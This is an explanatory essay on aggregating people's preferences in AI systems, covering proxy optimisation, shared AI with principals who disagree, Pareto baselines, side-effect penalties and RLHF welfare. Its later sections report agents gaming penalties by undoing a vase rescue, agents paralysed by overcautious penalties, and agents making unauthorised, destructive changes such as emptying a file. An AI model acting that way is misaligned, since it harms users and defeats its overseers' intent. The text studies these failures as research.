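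They illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimisation can first raise the total to its maximum of 20, with all four at 5. But it then continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

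The liver scheme does not meet the theorem's assumptions because its software can only choose among the people on a list. It cannot lower a patient's quality of life slightly to add a few days to the score. A transplant also usually improves both the counted and the omitted parts of a recipient's life. Survival after year five therefore doesn't fall to its minimum. The omission still does harm when the counted and omitted parts conflict, as they do if younger patients have lower scores but more years ahead of them.

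Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which people revise the proxy as the world changes. If the optimiser wastes nothing and the proxy counts the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. People must then update the proxy before conditions change too much. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among works that propose limiting an optimiser's power. The liver scheme is a slow and limited optimiser, but people have revised it even more slowly. The first estimates stayed in use until 2022, and PSC Support complains that some agreed adjustments had waited more than five years.

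### Is the sum to blame?

Three things could explain why older patients rank higher: adding up benefits, cutting them off at five years, and predicting them badly. Applying other criteria to the same predictions tests the first. Take one liver and the two median patients from the Edinburgh study. If the older patient gets it, the two live 1,599 and 861 days of the next five years, a total of 2,460. If the younger patient gets it, they live 263 and 1,573 days, a total of 1,836. The sum favours the older patient, but so does maximin, because 861 is more than 263. The Nash product agrees if the disagreement point is zero. (If it were survival without a transplant, either choice would score zero, because one patient would gain nothing.)

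The criteria separate only when the illustrative lifetimes of 30 and ten years replace the five-year figures.

| Criterion | Who gets the liver, five-year survival | Who gets the liver, lifetime survival |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | older patient | younger patient |
| Nash product, disagreement point zero | older patient | older patient, narrowly |
| Maximin | older patient | older patient |

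Summing lifetimes would thus remove the complaint about younger patients and probably create one from older patients, who would more often die waiting. The older patients' complaint would be a fairer objection to summing, because the present ranking results mainly from the five-year limit.

Prediction error is harder to assess. A threefold difference in predicted survival at equal severity scores looks suspicious, but older people may well die sooner with the same blood results. Attia and colleagues say only that limited follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. Better predictions could narrow the gap in the first row of the Edinburgh figures, but later decades would still not count, so the time limit would still put the patients likely to die soonest near the top.

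Ranking by urgency can increase total life gained. If one patient will die within a year and another can wait three, giving the first liver to the urgent patient may save both, provided a second arrives in time. But new urgent patients keep joining the list, so someone who can wait may be outranked repeatedly. People with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in early adulthood, report such long waits, and one patient described the experience to the charities as "existing" rather than living.

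This complaint does count against the sum, since a total does not reflect whether the same people keep losing. NHS Blood and Transplant dealt with one such group outside the formula. It sets aside a randomly chosen 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage and offers them, in order of waiting time, to patients whose main problem is something like intractable itching rather than a high risk of death.

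## One machine serving two principals with different beliefs

NHS Blood and Transplant alone decides what its liver ranking should maximise, but two companies or countries that jointly owned an AI system would have to agree on its objective. Each owner would be a principal, someone on whose behalf the system acts. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) starts from the common view that such a system should follow a Pareto optimal policy. A policy specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations, and each principal judges it by expected utility. If the principals disagree about the facts, a Pareto optimal policy can transfer nearly all control to one of them.

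### Why Pareto optimality settles so little

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot can give Alice everything, give Bob everything or split the cake in half, and all three choices are Pareto optimal. A coin toss for the whole cake is not Pareto optimal, because it gives each person an expected utility of 15, while the even split gives each 20.

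Pareto optimality alone therefore allows the robot to give Alice everything, as in the earlier division example. Critch acknowledges that serving one principal "without regard for player 2" is Pareto optimal, and that two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. The principals still need a way to choose from the Pareto-optimal set.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, choosing from this set amounts to choosing weights for a sum. Applied to a machine, the assumptions are that the machine and all its principals maximise expected utility, that they all agree on the probabilities, and that the machine is indifferent between two options whenever every principal is. The machine's utility function must then be, up to a constant,

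U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the machine must also prefer whatever every principal prefers, it can use weights that are zero or positive.

The proof starts from the indifference assumption, which implies that the value the machine puts on an option depends only on the principals' expected utilities. For example, a coin toss between utilities of (30, 0) and (0, 30) gives each principal an expected 15. As an expected utility maximiser, the machine must value the toss at the average of its values for the two outcomes. It must put the same value on any other option that gives both principals 15, since they are indifferent between that option and the toss. The machine's value for the average of two utility pairs therefore always equals the average of its values for each pair, and only a linear function (plus a constant) has this property.

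*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post, uses the theorem to argue against giving an AI an extra preference for equality. (CEV is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what humanity would want after reflection.) Suppose a robot is sharing a cake between Alice and Bob. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, but cutting it spoils some of it, so half is worth only 14. Both would rather toss a coin for the whole cake, which gives each an expected 15. If the robot's penalty for unequal outcomes is large enough, it will cut the cake anyway.

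But maximising the sum can also conflict with fairness. With equal weights, the robot is indifferent between tossing the coin and handing Alice the cake. A commenter on the post objects that fair bargainers may strictly prefer the toss to either certain outcome. An expected utility maximiser cannot have that preference, because a lottery's expected utility cannot exceed the utility of its best prize. Anyone who shares the preference has reason to reject the assumption that the machine should maximise expected utility.

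The theorem also provides no way to choose the weights, so the ethical decision about how much each person's interests count must come from outside it. In the original cake example, Alice gets everything if her share of the total weight is above 2/3, the robot splits the cake if her share is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Bob gets everything if it is below 1/3. Even a weight of zero for Bob is consistent with the theorem. "Equal weights" means nothing until someone chooses a scale for each person's utility. One convention, which *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) attributes to Florian Brandl, rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. Bargaining is another way to set the weights.

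### What changes when the principals disagree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call the assumption of shared probabilities "rather restrictive", since many disagreements are about how to reach a common goal. Critch's example drops this assumption. Before dividing the cake, the robot will see it with either a red or a green tint. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. Neither cares about the colour.

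Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a cake is red, Bob is 90% sure that it is green, and each values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. If a policy gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer it to an even split. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this policy to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year may not affect anything else the two people do, but it matters to whoever holds the stakes because it determines who gets paid.

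A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. At exactly 2/3 or 1/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, but the other person could then expect no more than 20.

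Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it chooses each action to maximise

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(o | a) is the probability, under Alice's original beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its past actions. E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility from the action under consideration. The machine calculates it using Alice's beliefs, updated on the same observations, and assumes that it will follow the same rule at every later step. The second term is defined the same way for Bob. The formula is recursive, so the machine solves the last step first and works backwards.

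The probabilities appear because the machine's problem can be recast as one in which a hidden coin has already decided which of two worlds is real. With probability w₁ the world works as Alice believes and only her utility matters, and with probability w₂ it works as Bob believes and only his matters. The policy with the highest expected utility in this imaginary problem also maximises the weighted sum of the utilities that Alice and Bob each expect. Each observation is evidence about the coin, so Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the corresponding principal assigned to the observation. If the principals share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

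A machine that learns which principal predicts better should rely more on that principal's predictions. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, it also gives more weight to that principal's interests. Critch calls this "a little counterintuitive", but any policy that didn't do it would pass up a bet that both principals wanted. The starting weights can still be 1 and 0, so the set of Pareto-optimal policies still includes dictatorship by one principal.

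### From equal weights to 729 to 1

Suppose the weights start equal. One red observation multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so their ratio becomes 9 to 1. If both principals treat the observations as independent and each keeps the same probability of red throughout, three reds in a row make the ratio 729 to 1.

How little Bob then gets depends on the utilities. With the cake, any ratio of weights above 2 to 1 leaves Bob with nothing. If each person's utility were instead the logarithm of their share of a divisible good, the best division would be proportional to the weights.

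| Reds in a row | Alice's advance probability | Bob's advance probability | Weights, Alice to Bob | Bob's share with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 729 to 1 | 0.14% |

Bob agrees to this because he assigns a probability of only 0.001 to three reds and 0.729 to three greens, which would give him the same power over Alice. More observations make the deal more attractive. If the robot observes three tints before dividing one cake, the principal whose colour is in the majority gets all of it. Each principal believes their own colour has a 97.2 per cent chance of a majority, so each expects a utility of 29.16.

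These expectations cannot both come true, because they add up to more than 58 and no division of the cake gives a total above 40. The policy both principals agreed to always gives a total of 30, the lowest possible without throwing cake away.

The winner may not be the better forecaster. Suppose red and green are equally likely, so Alice and Bob are equally wrong. After 100 observations, the numbers of reds and greens will typically differ by about eight, and a difference of eight makes the ratio of their weights about 43 million to 1. The disagreement also does not have to be large. If Alice says 0.55 and Bob says 0.45, and Alice is right, the ratio reaches 729 to 1 after about 330 observations on average, which an AI system might take in within a few minutes.

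Open-mindedness offers some protection. If Bob had given a 10 per cent chance to Alice's whole view, his probability for any sequence would be at least a tenth of hers, so Alice's weight could never exceed ten times Bob's. Without such overlap, beliefs can matter more than the original bargain. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied Pareto optimal allocations in whole economies and found that beliefs and patience alone determine whose shares vanish in the long run.

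### The frozen lake experiment

Desai and colleagues built a small agent that follows the recursion and put it in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the agent would slip to an unintended neighbouring square 20 per cent of the time.

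In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row and turned towards goal 1. Principal 2 had given eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so Principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the second run the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored that weight. If Principal 1 had allowed even a 1 per cent chance of slipping, about 15 successful moves would have restored its relative weight.

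Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how each losing principal would judge the agent's prospects. They did this because a principal who sees the agent turn away may be tempted to end the cooperation. Principal 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned at frame 9, after which the expected reward dropped sharply.

The experiment confirms that the mathematics can be implemented in software, but only on a tiny grid with beliefs that the researchers supplied. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, raised harder practical problems, doubting that people could state their beliefs precisely enough or would accept a Pareto optimal outcome that seemed unfair to them.

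### Agreement for opposite reasons

The case for the shifting weights depends on the premise that a policy is better if both principals prefer it. Philippe Mongin challenges this premise in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a 1997 paper published much later (Mongin 2015). He imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to how they live. Everyone favours the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside decision-maker no reason to build.

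Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example. Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing (and dying) at −5. Both will want to fight if each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. Alice and Bob likewise want opposite outcomes and agree only because they also hold opposite beliefs.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to be indifferent between two options when everyone in it is, but only if everyone agrees on the options' probabilities. They proved that society's utility must then be a weighted combination of individual utilities, and its beliefs a weighted combination of individual beliefs. A robot built this way with equal weights would split the cake whatever its colour. Updating the combined belief would still move it towards whoever predicted better, so the robot could learn from Alice's success without giving her interests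 more weight.

Averaging beliefs can also go wrong. Mongin describes two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn that contains only a few white ones. Each draws white, assumes the other drew black, and concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Any average of their beliefs leads to the same conclusion, but an observer who hears both opinions can work out that both drew white. *Bayesian social aggregation* makes the related criticism that the restricted condition can contradict what everyone would prefer if they pooled their information. This is less of a problem in Critch's setting, where the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But it is a good reason to have principals share their evidence before anyone combines their opinions or lets them bet.

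### Is it just a fair bet?

Defenders of the shifting weights can reply that Alice and Bob are adults who made a bet. Both knew the terms and thought the odds were favourable, so the loser has no right to complain. A robot that refuses to settle the bet seems to overrule both owners.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, answer by comparing two mathematically identical trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two people with a dollar each bet it on next year's oil price because they disagree about the odds. The fruit trade benefits both, since tastes can't be wrong. The bet leaves one of them with nothing, and their probabilities can't both be right. They propose testing whether there is a single shared probability at which all the parties would prefer the change. The cake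 policy fails this test because Alice would prefer it only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

Some deals are sound even though the parties disagree. In another of their examples, an inventor puts the chance of a start-up's success at 0.9 and an investor puts it at 0.3, but both would want the investor to fund it if they agreed on either figure. The deal moves risk to someone more willing to bear it. A shared AI could make deals like this without letting one principal's interests take over.

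A bet is also fair only if both sides state their odds honestly. The rule can reward lying, although one of the NIPS reviewers thought it would discourage cheating because a model that explains the observations well gets more weight. Suppose Bob really gives green a probability of 0.6, while Alice still gives red 0.9. If both report honestly, a red cake makes the weights 9 to 4 and Alice gets all of it, so Bob expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Bob claims the colours are equally likely, a red cake makes the weights 9 to 5 and the robot splits it, while Bob still gets all of a green one. By his real beliefs, the lie raises his expected utility to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

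The reply is reasonable when the stake is a cake or $100, which the loser can bear to lose. It is much weaker when the stake is lasting control of a powerful system, especially if the principals are governments whose citizens never agreed to bet. The principals also may not honour the bet. Critch and Russell note that they must remain willing to keep to the contract after it has gone against one of them, and the one who stands to lose may still be able to switch the system off.

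However, forbidding the bet makes the shared robot less attractive to Alice and Bob, who each expect 20 from it under fixed equal weights instead of 27. Whether 20 is enough for them to share it depends on what each could get without it. Critch and Russell want shared systems to be attractive because countries that cannot agree on one may race to build their own, with less time for safety.

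## Requiring that nobody end up worse off than a baseline

One way to make a shared AI system attractive to every principal is to guarantee that nobody does worse with it than without it. The system is then allowed to make only Pareto improvements on a baseline, the state of the world from which it measures gains and losses. If Bob already owns half of the cake in the earlier example, the robot can't give Alice all of it, even though that outcome is Pareto optimal.

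The rule also makes it unnecessary to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. A change that helps some people and harms nobody is an improvement whatever weights one chooses. But few changes meet that condition, and those that do can leave a very unequal distribution in place.

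### Why almost no large change qualifies

Suppose a new traffic system would save time for most of a town's 10,000 residents, but each resident independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending up worse off. The probability that the system harms nobody is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. For a 99 per cent chance of harming nobody, the risk to each resident would have to be about one in a million, or about one in 800 billion if the change affected eight billion people.

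An AI that must be nearly certain that it will harm nobody would therefore reject the traffic system and almost anything else on that scale. If the baseline is the present state of the world, leaving everything alone always satisfies the rule. The result is a corner solution in which everyone's gain is zero.

Requiring a high probability of no harm can also have the odd effect of favouring a small risk of harming everyone over other risks with the same average harm. Suppose another traffic system has a 0.1 per cent chance of harming all 10,000 residents at once. Like the first system, it harms ten people on average, but it has a 99.9 per cent chance of harming nobody. A rule that requires 99 per cent confidence of no harm would therefore allow this system and forbid the first.

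A designer could instead apply the rule to expected utility. If each resident's likely gain outweighs the small risk, everyone is better off in expectation and the town gets its traffic system. About ten people still lose, and the rule no longer protects them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures such losses by the "harm rate", the proportion of individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average, and argues that ignoring these losses leads to overly aggressive policies. Capping the harm rate would allow more actions than forbidding all harm, but whoever sets the cap has to decide how many people may lose so that others gain.

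### Keeping whatever the baseline contains

Perfect foresight would solve the problem of risk, but the rule would still favour whoever is ahead at the baseline. In the first division example, A gets x of one unit of a good and B gets the rest, and their utilities are 2x and 1 − x. If A starts with all of it, nothing can help B without hurting A, so the AI must leave B with nothing. It must also leave any other division of the whole unit as it is.

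The AI can change the division only if the baseline leaves some of the good unused. Suppose A and B each have a quarter of the good and the other half is unused. Any division that uses the whole unit and gives each of them at least a quarter is a Pareto improvement. If the AI maximises the utilitarian sum within those limits, A gets the entire unused half and B gains nothing. The constraint stops the AI from taking B's quarter, but maximising the sum still produces the most extreme division allowed.

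Hicks pointed out in a footnote that many optima cannot be reached from a given starting point without leaving somebody worse off. The economist Amartya Sen remarked that an economy can be Pareto optimal with some people in luxury and others in misery, so long as nobody can help the miserable without cutting into the luxury of the rich. An AI restricted to Pareto improvements would have to leave that economy unchanged.

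The rule can also protect an arrangement merely because it came first. The UK's 2018 liver scheme shifted some transplants from younger to older patients, so the rule would have blocked it. Now that the scheme exists, the rule would also block shifting those transplants back.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists in the 1930s wanted to recommend reforms without giving every loser a veto. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes the test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought whether to actually compensate the landowners was a political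 question.

Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that Vilfredo Pareto, after whom Pareto optimality is named, was stricter and thought compensation should count only if somebody carries it out. If nobody does, the losers have no protection. When there is only one good, the Kaldor-Hicks test compares the total amounts people receive. If A and B each have a quarter of the good and half lies unused, giving A everything passes the test even though it leaves B with nothing, because A could return B's quarter and still have three quarters.

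Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that, with two goods, a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Suppose Ann values one fish as much as two loaves, while Bob values one loaf as much as two fish. One policy produces six loaves and the other produces six fish. The table measures Ann's utility in loaves and Bob's in fish, but the argument does not depend on comparing their utilities.

| Outcome | Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
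|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread policy | 5 loaves | 1 loaf | 5 | 2 |
| Fish policy | 1 fish | 5 fish | 2 | 5 |
| Fish policy, if Bob gave Ann two fish | 3 fish | 3 fish | 6 | 3 |
| Bread policy, if Ann gave Bob two loaves | 3 loaves | 3 loaves | 3 | 6 |

Going from bread to fish helps Bob and hurts Ann. It passes because Bob could give Ann two fish, leaving both better off than under the bread policy. Going back to bread also passes, because Ann could give Bob two loaves, leaving both better off than under the fish policy.

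An AI that made every change that passed the test could therefore cycle between policies and destroy wealth in the process. Suppose the return to bread yields only 5.5 loaves, with 4.75 for Ann and 0.75 for Bob. The change still passes, because splitting those loaves equally would make both better off than under the fish policy. After two approved changes, Ann and Bob each have a quarter of a loaf less than at the start.

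Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. This blocks both moves in the example. But Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the verdict still depends on how people divide the goods. The double test ranks the fish policy above the bread policy if each person gets three fish, but not under the original division of the same six fish. Samuelson proposed approving a change only if it offers better possibilities however people divide the goods. Neither policy meets that condition here. A test this demanding would bring back much of the paralysis that Kaldor and Hicks were trying to avoid.

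Lawyers and philosophers have used these reversals to question benefit-cost analysis, according to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Adding up gains and losses in money is consistent if relative prices stay the same, which is a reasonable assumption for a new road. The assumption is much less reasonable for an AI that can reorganise a whole economy, so the objection is stronger in that case.

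Rankings based on harm can also be circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. This can happen if a third of patients do best on C, then B, then A; a third on B, then A, then C; and a third on A, then C, then B. Switching from A to B, B to C or C to A then helps two thirds of patients and harms one third. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking but allows large gains for some patients to outweigh harm to others.

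### Penalties for an AI agent's side effects

AI safety researchers ran into similar problems when they tried to stop agents from breaking things. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. If the reward is for crossing a room quickly, the agent has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general remedy, which replaces the reward with

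reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

A larger β makes the penalty closer to a ban. The baseline here is a state of the agent's surroundings, not a list of people's welfare. One measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase is penalized because no later action can restore a state with an intact vase.

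"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" compares three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and touching the sushi doesn't get it there any faster. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a deviation from the starting state even though the agent didn't cause it. Agents with a relative reachability penalty based on the starting state learned to take the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty left it alone most of the time.

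The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty tested, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Without any penalty, it nearly always rescued the vase and left it off the belt.

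The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from work by Alexander Turner and others, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent rescues the vase, the intact vase becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. Agents using this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour.

But a baseline that updates at each step can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so the new baseline includes its breaking. The software therefore has to simulate the later effects of each action. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent driving on a winding road, because it leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it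 anyway.

### What later work changed

Two years later, the same group recommended against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). They imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. A baseline that runs from the start still contains an intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

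The new method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. A version using neural networks interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without this filter and 0.05 times with it. The method still needs a baseline policy, and the paper leaves the question of how to choose one to future work.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that no existing baseline could distinguish useful undoing, such as closing the door, from harmful undoing, such as returning the vase to the belt. They also described how penalizing deviations from a baseline can paralyze an agent. In a chaotic environment, even walking across a room eventually changes the weather, so every action deviates greatly from the baseline. A large penalty then stops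 the agent from acting at all, while a small one may not prevent real damage. As designers gradually lower the penalty, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to being unsafe.

In another of their examples, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. It would also have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Lindner and colleagues argue that designers still have to specify which effects are good and which are bad, a large part of the work the penalty was meant to save them.

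Some researchers still use the stepwise baseline, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). Paralysis also remains easy to produce. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training an agent on a penalty alone reduced its task success to zero in every run, and recommends keeping the task reward alongside the penalty.

Others no longer treat inaction as the default baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands decisions to a human, which makes more sense than inaction in a moving car. Under guidance for Anthropic's Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude should weigh costs and benefits and never regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

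Recent tests of language-model agents also look for specific unwanted actions instead of measuring distance from a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorise. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent, falling to 4.1 per cent without ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first.

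*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in coding tasks. In one, an agent had to append one file to another without duplicating the text if the script ran again, and it did so by emptying the second file. The agents tested completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm in question. Because the benchmark contains only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused the harm, these figures show that stronger models still have the problem, but not how often agents cause damage in ordinary use.

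Checking authorisation avoids the sushi and vase problems, since nobody asked the agent to take the dish or put the vase back. But it protects the user more than it protects anyone else. If a manager tells an agent to cancel a colleague's project, the agent is authorised to do it, however much the colleague loses.

### Protecting people without freezing everything

The best argument for a baseline is that it stops an AI from sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. In the earlier example, where maximising the sum gives everything to one person out of a million, this rule would let the other 999,999 keep what they had, even if the AI had badly overestimated how much that one person benefits. The rule also fits a common account of harm, summarised in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), in which a decision harms a person if they would have been better off without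 it.

The value of this protection depends on what people have at the baseline. The rule protects the income a landowner gets from the Corn Laws as firmly as a poor family's food. It also gives people a reason to seize what they can before the AI records the baseline, since the rule will protect their gains. Choosing an earlier date or an imaginary fair starting point would prevent this, but it requires the ethical judgement about distribution that the rule seemed to avoid.

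A welfare floor can protect people from being sacrificed by guaranteeing each of them a minimum that need not depend on what they already own. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest requiring that a trained model leave nobody worse off than a random one would. A disagreement point, as in the radio example, would also affect how people share the gains. If A starts with the whole good and the floor is a utility of 1/4, the AI may now take some of the good from A to help B, as long as A keeps at least an eighth of it and B gets at least a quarter. Maximising the sum of utilities would still give B exactly a quarter, so whoever sets the floor also decides how much B gets.

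## Training a language model for the largest total satisfaction

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgements of people who disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer, and the developer pools their choices to train one model for everyone. Pooling settles the disagreements, usually without anyone deciding how. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and combining them deliberately. They work out how a model would behave if it maximised the weighted sum of everyone's utility, and what would have to be given up to protect the people who lose out.

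### Three annotators and two kinds of question

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often, which helps most users a little and hurts poorer students a lot.

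A small version of this case shows how Wojtowicz and colleagues' model works. Suppose the chatbot gets two kinds of question equally often. On the first it can mention the grant or omit it, and on the second it can give a long or short answer.

| Annotator | Utility gained if the answer mentions the grant | Utility gained if the answer is long |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 3 |
| Ben | −2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 5 | −1 |
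| Sum | 2 | 3 |

In the model, every response has the same set of features, such as length, and every person has a weight for each feature. A person's utility from a response is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by that person's weight for that feature. The example has two features, and each annotator's row lists their weights.

Welfare here means the gain over a model that picks between two responses by tossing a coin. If the chatbot mentions the grant with probability p and gives a long answer with probability q, Ana's gain over the two questions is

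−1 × (p − ½) + 3 × (q − ½)

The brackets are the same for everyone, and only the weights in front of them differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the list of such quantities the model's impact. In general it is

ψ = average over questions of (difference in features between the two responses) × (probability of choosing the first − ½)

Person n's welfare is then θₙ · ψ, the sum of the person's weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of ψ. (The formula averages over questions and the example adds them, so the only difference is that the formula's numbers are half as large.) Welfare depends in a complicated way on the language model's parameters, which may number in the billions, but it is linear in the impact ψ, which has only one entry per feature.

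### Why the largest total is at a corner

Since p and q can each be anything from 0 to 1, the feasible impacts in the example form a square. The coin-tossing model is at its centre, and the four models that always answer a given kind of question the same way are at its corners. Wojtowicz and colleagues' main theorem is that the feasible impacts always form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, that is symmetric about the coin-tossing model. Each question stretches the shape in one direction. Adding a third kind of question, whose responses differ in both features, would turn the square into a hexagon.

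Every impact inside the polytope corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters, apart from changes that don't affect any answer. A designer can therefore choose the welfare consequences first and then calculate the model that produces them. A model can only approach the corners, because a choice probability of exactly 0 or 1 would require infinitely large parameters.

The weighted sum of utilities is a linear objective, so some corner maximises it. At that corner, the model settles every question entirely in favour of the side with more weighted utility. No other model does as well, unless the two sides tie on some question. With equal weights, the sums in the example are 2 and 3, so the chatbot always mentions the grant and always gives long answers. Cleo gains 2, Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 0.5, for a total of 2.5.

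This corner is good for poorer students, since Cleo's large gain outweighs the annoyance of the other two. But the answers depend only on whether each sum is positive or negative. If the grant information were worth 3.1 to Cleo, the sum would be only 0.1 and the chatbot would still mention the grant every time, whereas at 2.9 it would never mention it. Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, which leaves the choice of weights open.

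### What a welfare floor costs

Suppose the designer requires that Ben do no worse than under the coin toss:

−2 × (p − ½) + 1 × (q − ½) ≥ 0

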